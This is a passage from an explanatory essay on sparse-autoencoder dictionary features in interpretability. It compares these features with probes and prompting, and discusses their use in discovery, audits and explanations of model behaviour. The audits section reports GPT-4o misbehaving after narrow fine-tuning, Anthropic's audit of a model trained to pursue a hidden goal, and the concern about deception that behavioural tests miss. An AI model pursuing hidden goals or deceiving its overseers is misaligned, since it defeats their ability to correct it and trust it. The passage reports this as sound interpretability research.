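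In the second comparison, AxBench, Wu and colleagues tested 500 concepts on Gemma 2 2B. Four simpler methods, including logistic regression and asking a language model whether the concept was present, detected the concepts better than the sparse autoencoder did. For steering, they amplified the feature that best predicted each concept, and a language model judged whether the response was fluent, relevant and about the concept. Telling the model in the prompt to include the concept and fine-tuning it on examples both worked better.

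Google DeepMind's interpretability team also found that ordinary probes detected harmful requests better than dictionary features did, especially when the kinds of requests weren't in the training data. The team later gave sparse autoencoders lower priority.

Peng and colleagues suggest that features do worse at detection because a reconstruction contains less information than the original activation. This is probably part of the explanation, but less information can help when there are few labels. With 20 examples and thousands of numbers in each activation, a probe can easily fit a coincidence, whereas a ready-made feature for basketball would need only a threshold. The dictionary's features were therefore most likely to outperform probes when labels were scarce, which makes their failure there more telling than the general argument about information.

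The steering result is weaker evidence against dictionaries. AxBench used one feature per concept, which puts a dictionary at a disadvantage if it splits the concept among several features. Prompting is also a very strong baseline, because developers train these models to follow instructions. A feature that a model really uses can still be a less effective way to control it than an English sentence.

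### Concepts that nobody specified in advance

Peng and colleagues still recommend dictionaries for discovering unknown concepts, and simpler methods for acting on known ones. They point out that researchers chose the concept beforehand in all of these comparisons. A probe can't be trained for a concept nobody has thought of, whereas a dictionary supplies a list of possible concepts to look through.

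One of their examples comes from Movva and colleagues, who wanted to know what makes people engage with news headlines. They trained a sparse autoencoder on embeddings (here, lists of numbers that each summarise a whole text) and selected features that predicted engagement. They then used the features' labels as hypotheses about what drives engagement. The dictionary for headlines included features for protests, how-to questions and cats, and one for speeches in the US Congress included a feature for people named Katie or Kathryn.

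Here a feature can be useful even though the model doesn't use it. The embedding is the model's output, so no later layer uses the feature. Movva and colleagues wanted to learn about readers, so they needed only a feature that tracked a pattern in the headlines.

The hypotheses still need testing. Some features will seem to predict engagement by chance, so researchers have to repeat the test on new headlines. Even a feature that predicts engagement again may not affect readers. For example, headlines about cats might do well because they tend to come with photographs of cats. An editor could check this by showing different headlines for the same article to randomly chosen readers.

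Once a dictionary has revealed a concept, simpler methods are probably better for acting on it. For example, someone who wants to monitor the concept in a million conversations should probably train a probe.

### Audits and explanations of behaviour

Developers have used features in a similar way to investigate models. In 2025 OpenAI studied why GPT-4o began to behave badly in unrelated conversations after fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad answers, such as incorrect health advice. The researchers used a dictionary to find features that had become more active, then steered with those features to see which ones affected the model's behavior. A feature that responded to quotations from immoral characters had an especially strong effect. Amplifying it made the original model misbehave, and suppressing it improved the fine-tuned model's behavior.

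The steering mattered because fine-tuning could have changed many features without any of them causing the bad behaviour. It was also a better test here than AxBench's, because the aim was to explain a change in the model rather than find the most effective way to control it.

In 2025, Anthropic tested auditing by training a model to pursue a hidden goal and asking four teams to discover it. Three succeeded, using methods that included dictionary features, conversations with the model and searches of its training data. The evidence that they were right is unusually good because the researchers had planted the goal. But the successful teams also had access to the training data, while the fourth team could only talk to the model, so the result doesn't show how much the features contributed.

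Peng and colleagues also cite Anthropic's work on how a model writes poetry. After a first line ending in "grab it", a feature for "rabbit" was active in Claude 3.5 Haiku before it began the second line, which suggested that it had planned the rhyme. When Anthropic's researchers suppressed the feature, the model ended the line with "habit" instead. This supports the planning explanation, although the same team proposed and tested it.

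These are successes that the developers chose to publish, so they don't show how often an audit that uses features would fail. Barez and colleagues think it is unclear whether current methods are suitable or sufficient for the most serious failures, such as deception that ordinary behavioural tests don't catch.

### Whether usefulness is enough

Someone might reply that the dispute over function no longer matters. If a catalogue leads geneticists to the right gene or engineers to the cause of bad behaviour, it has done its job. That is a good reason to keep the catalogue, but each success supports only the assumptions it depended on:

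| Use | What it depends on | What can still be false |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting assay results from DNA | The sequence largely determines the signal | The organism needs the activity |
| Choosing disease variants to test | Important sites are more common on the list than elsewhere | Most sites on the list are important |
| Suggesting what attracts readers | A feature tracks a pattern in headlines | The model uses the feature |
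| Explaining a model's bad behaviour | Changing a feature changes the behaviour | The other features on the list matter too |

A catalogue can save a lot of work even when most of its entries are wrong. Suppose that 20 out of 1,000 regions affect a disease, and a catalogue lists 100 regions, including 15 of those 20. Geneticists can find the 15 with 100 tests, whereas testing regions at random would take about 750. But the other 85 regions in the catalogue do not affect the disease, so a company that chose one of the 100 as a drug target without testing it would have an 85 per cent chance of being wrong.
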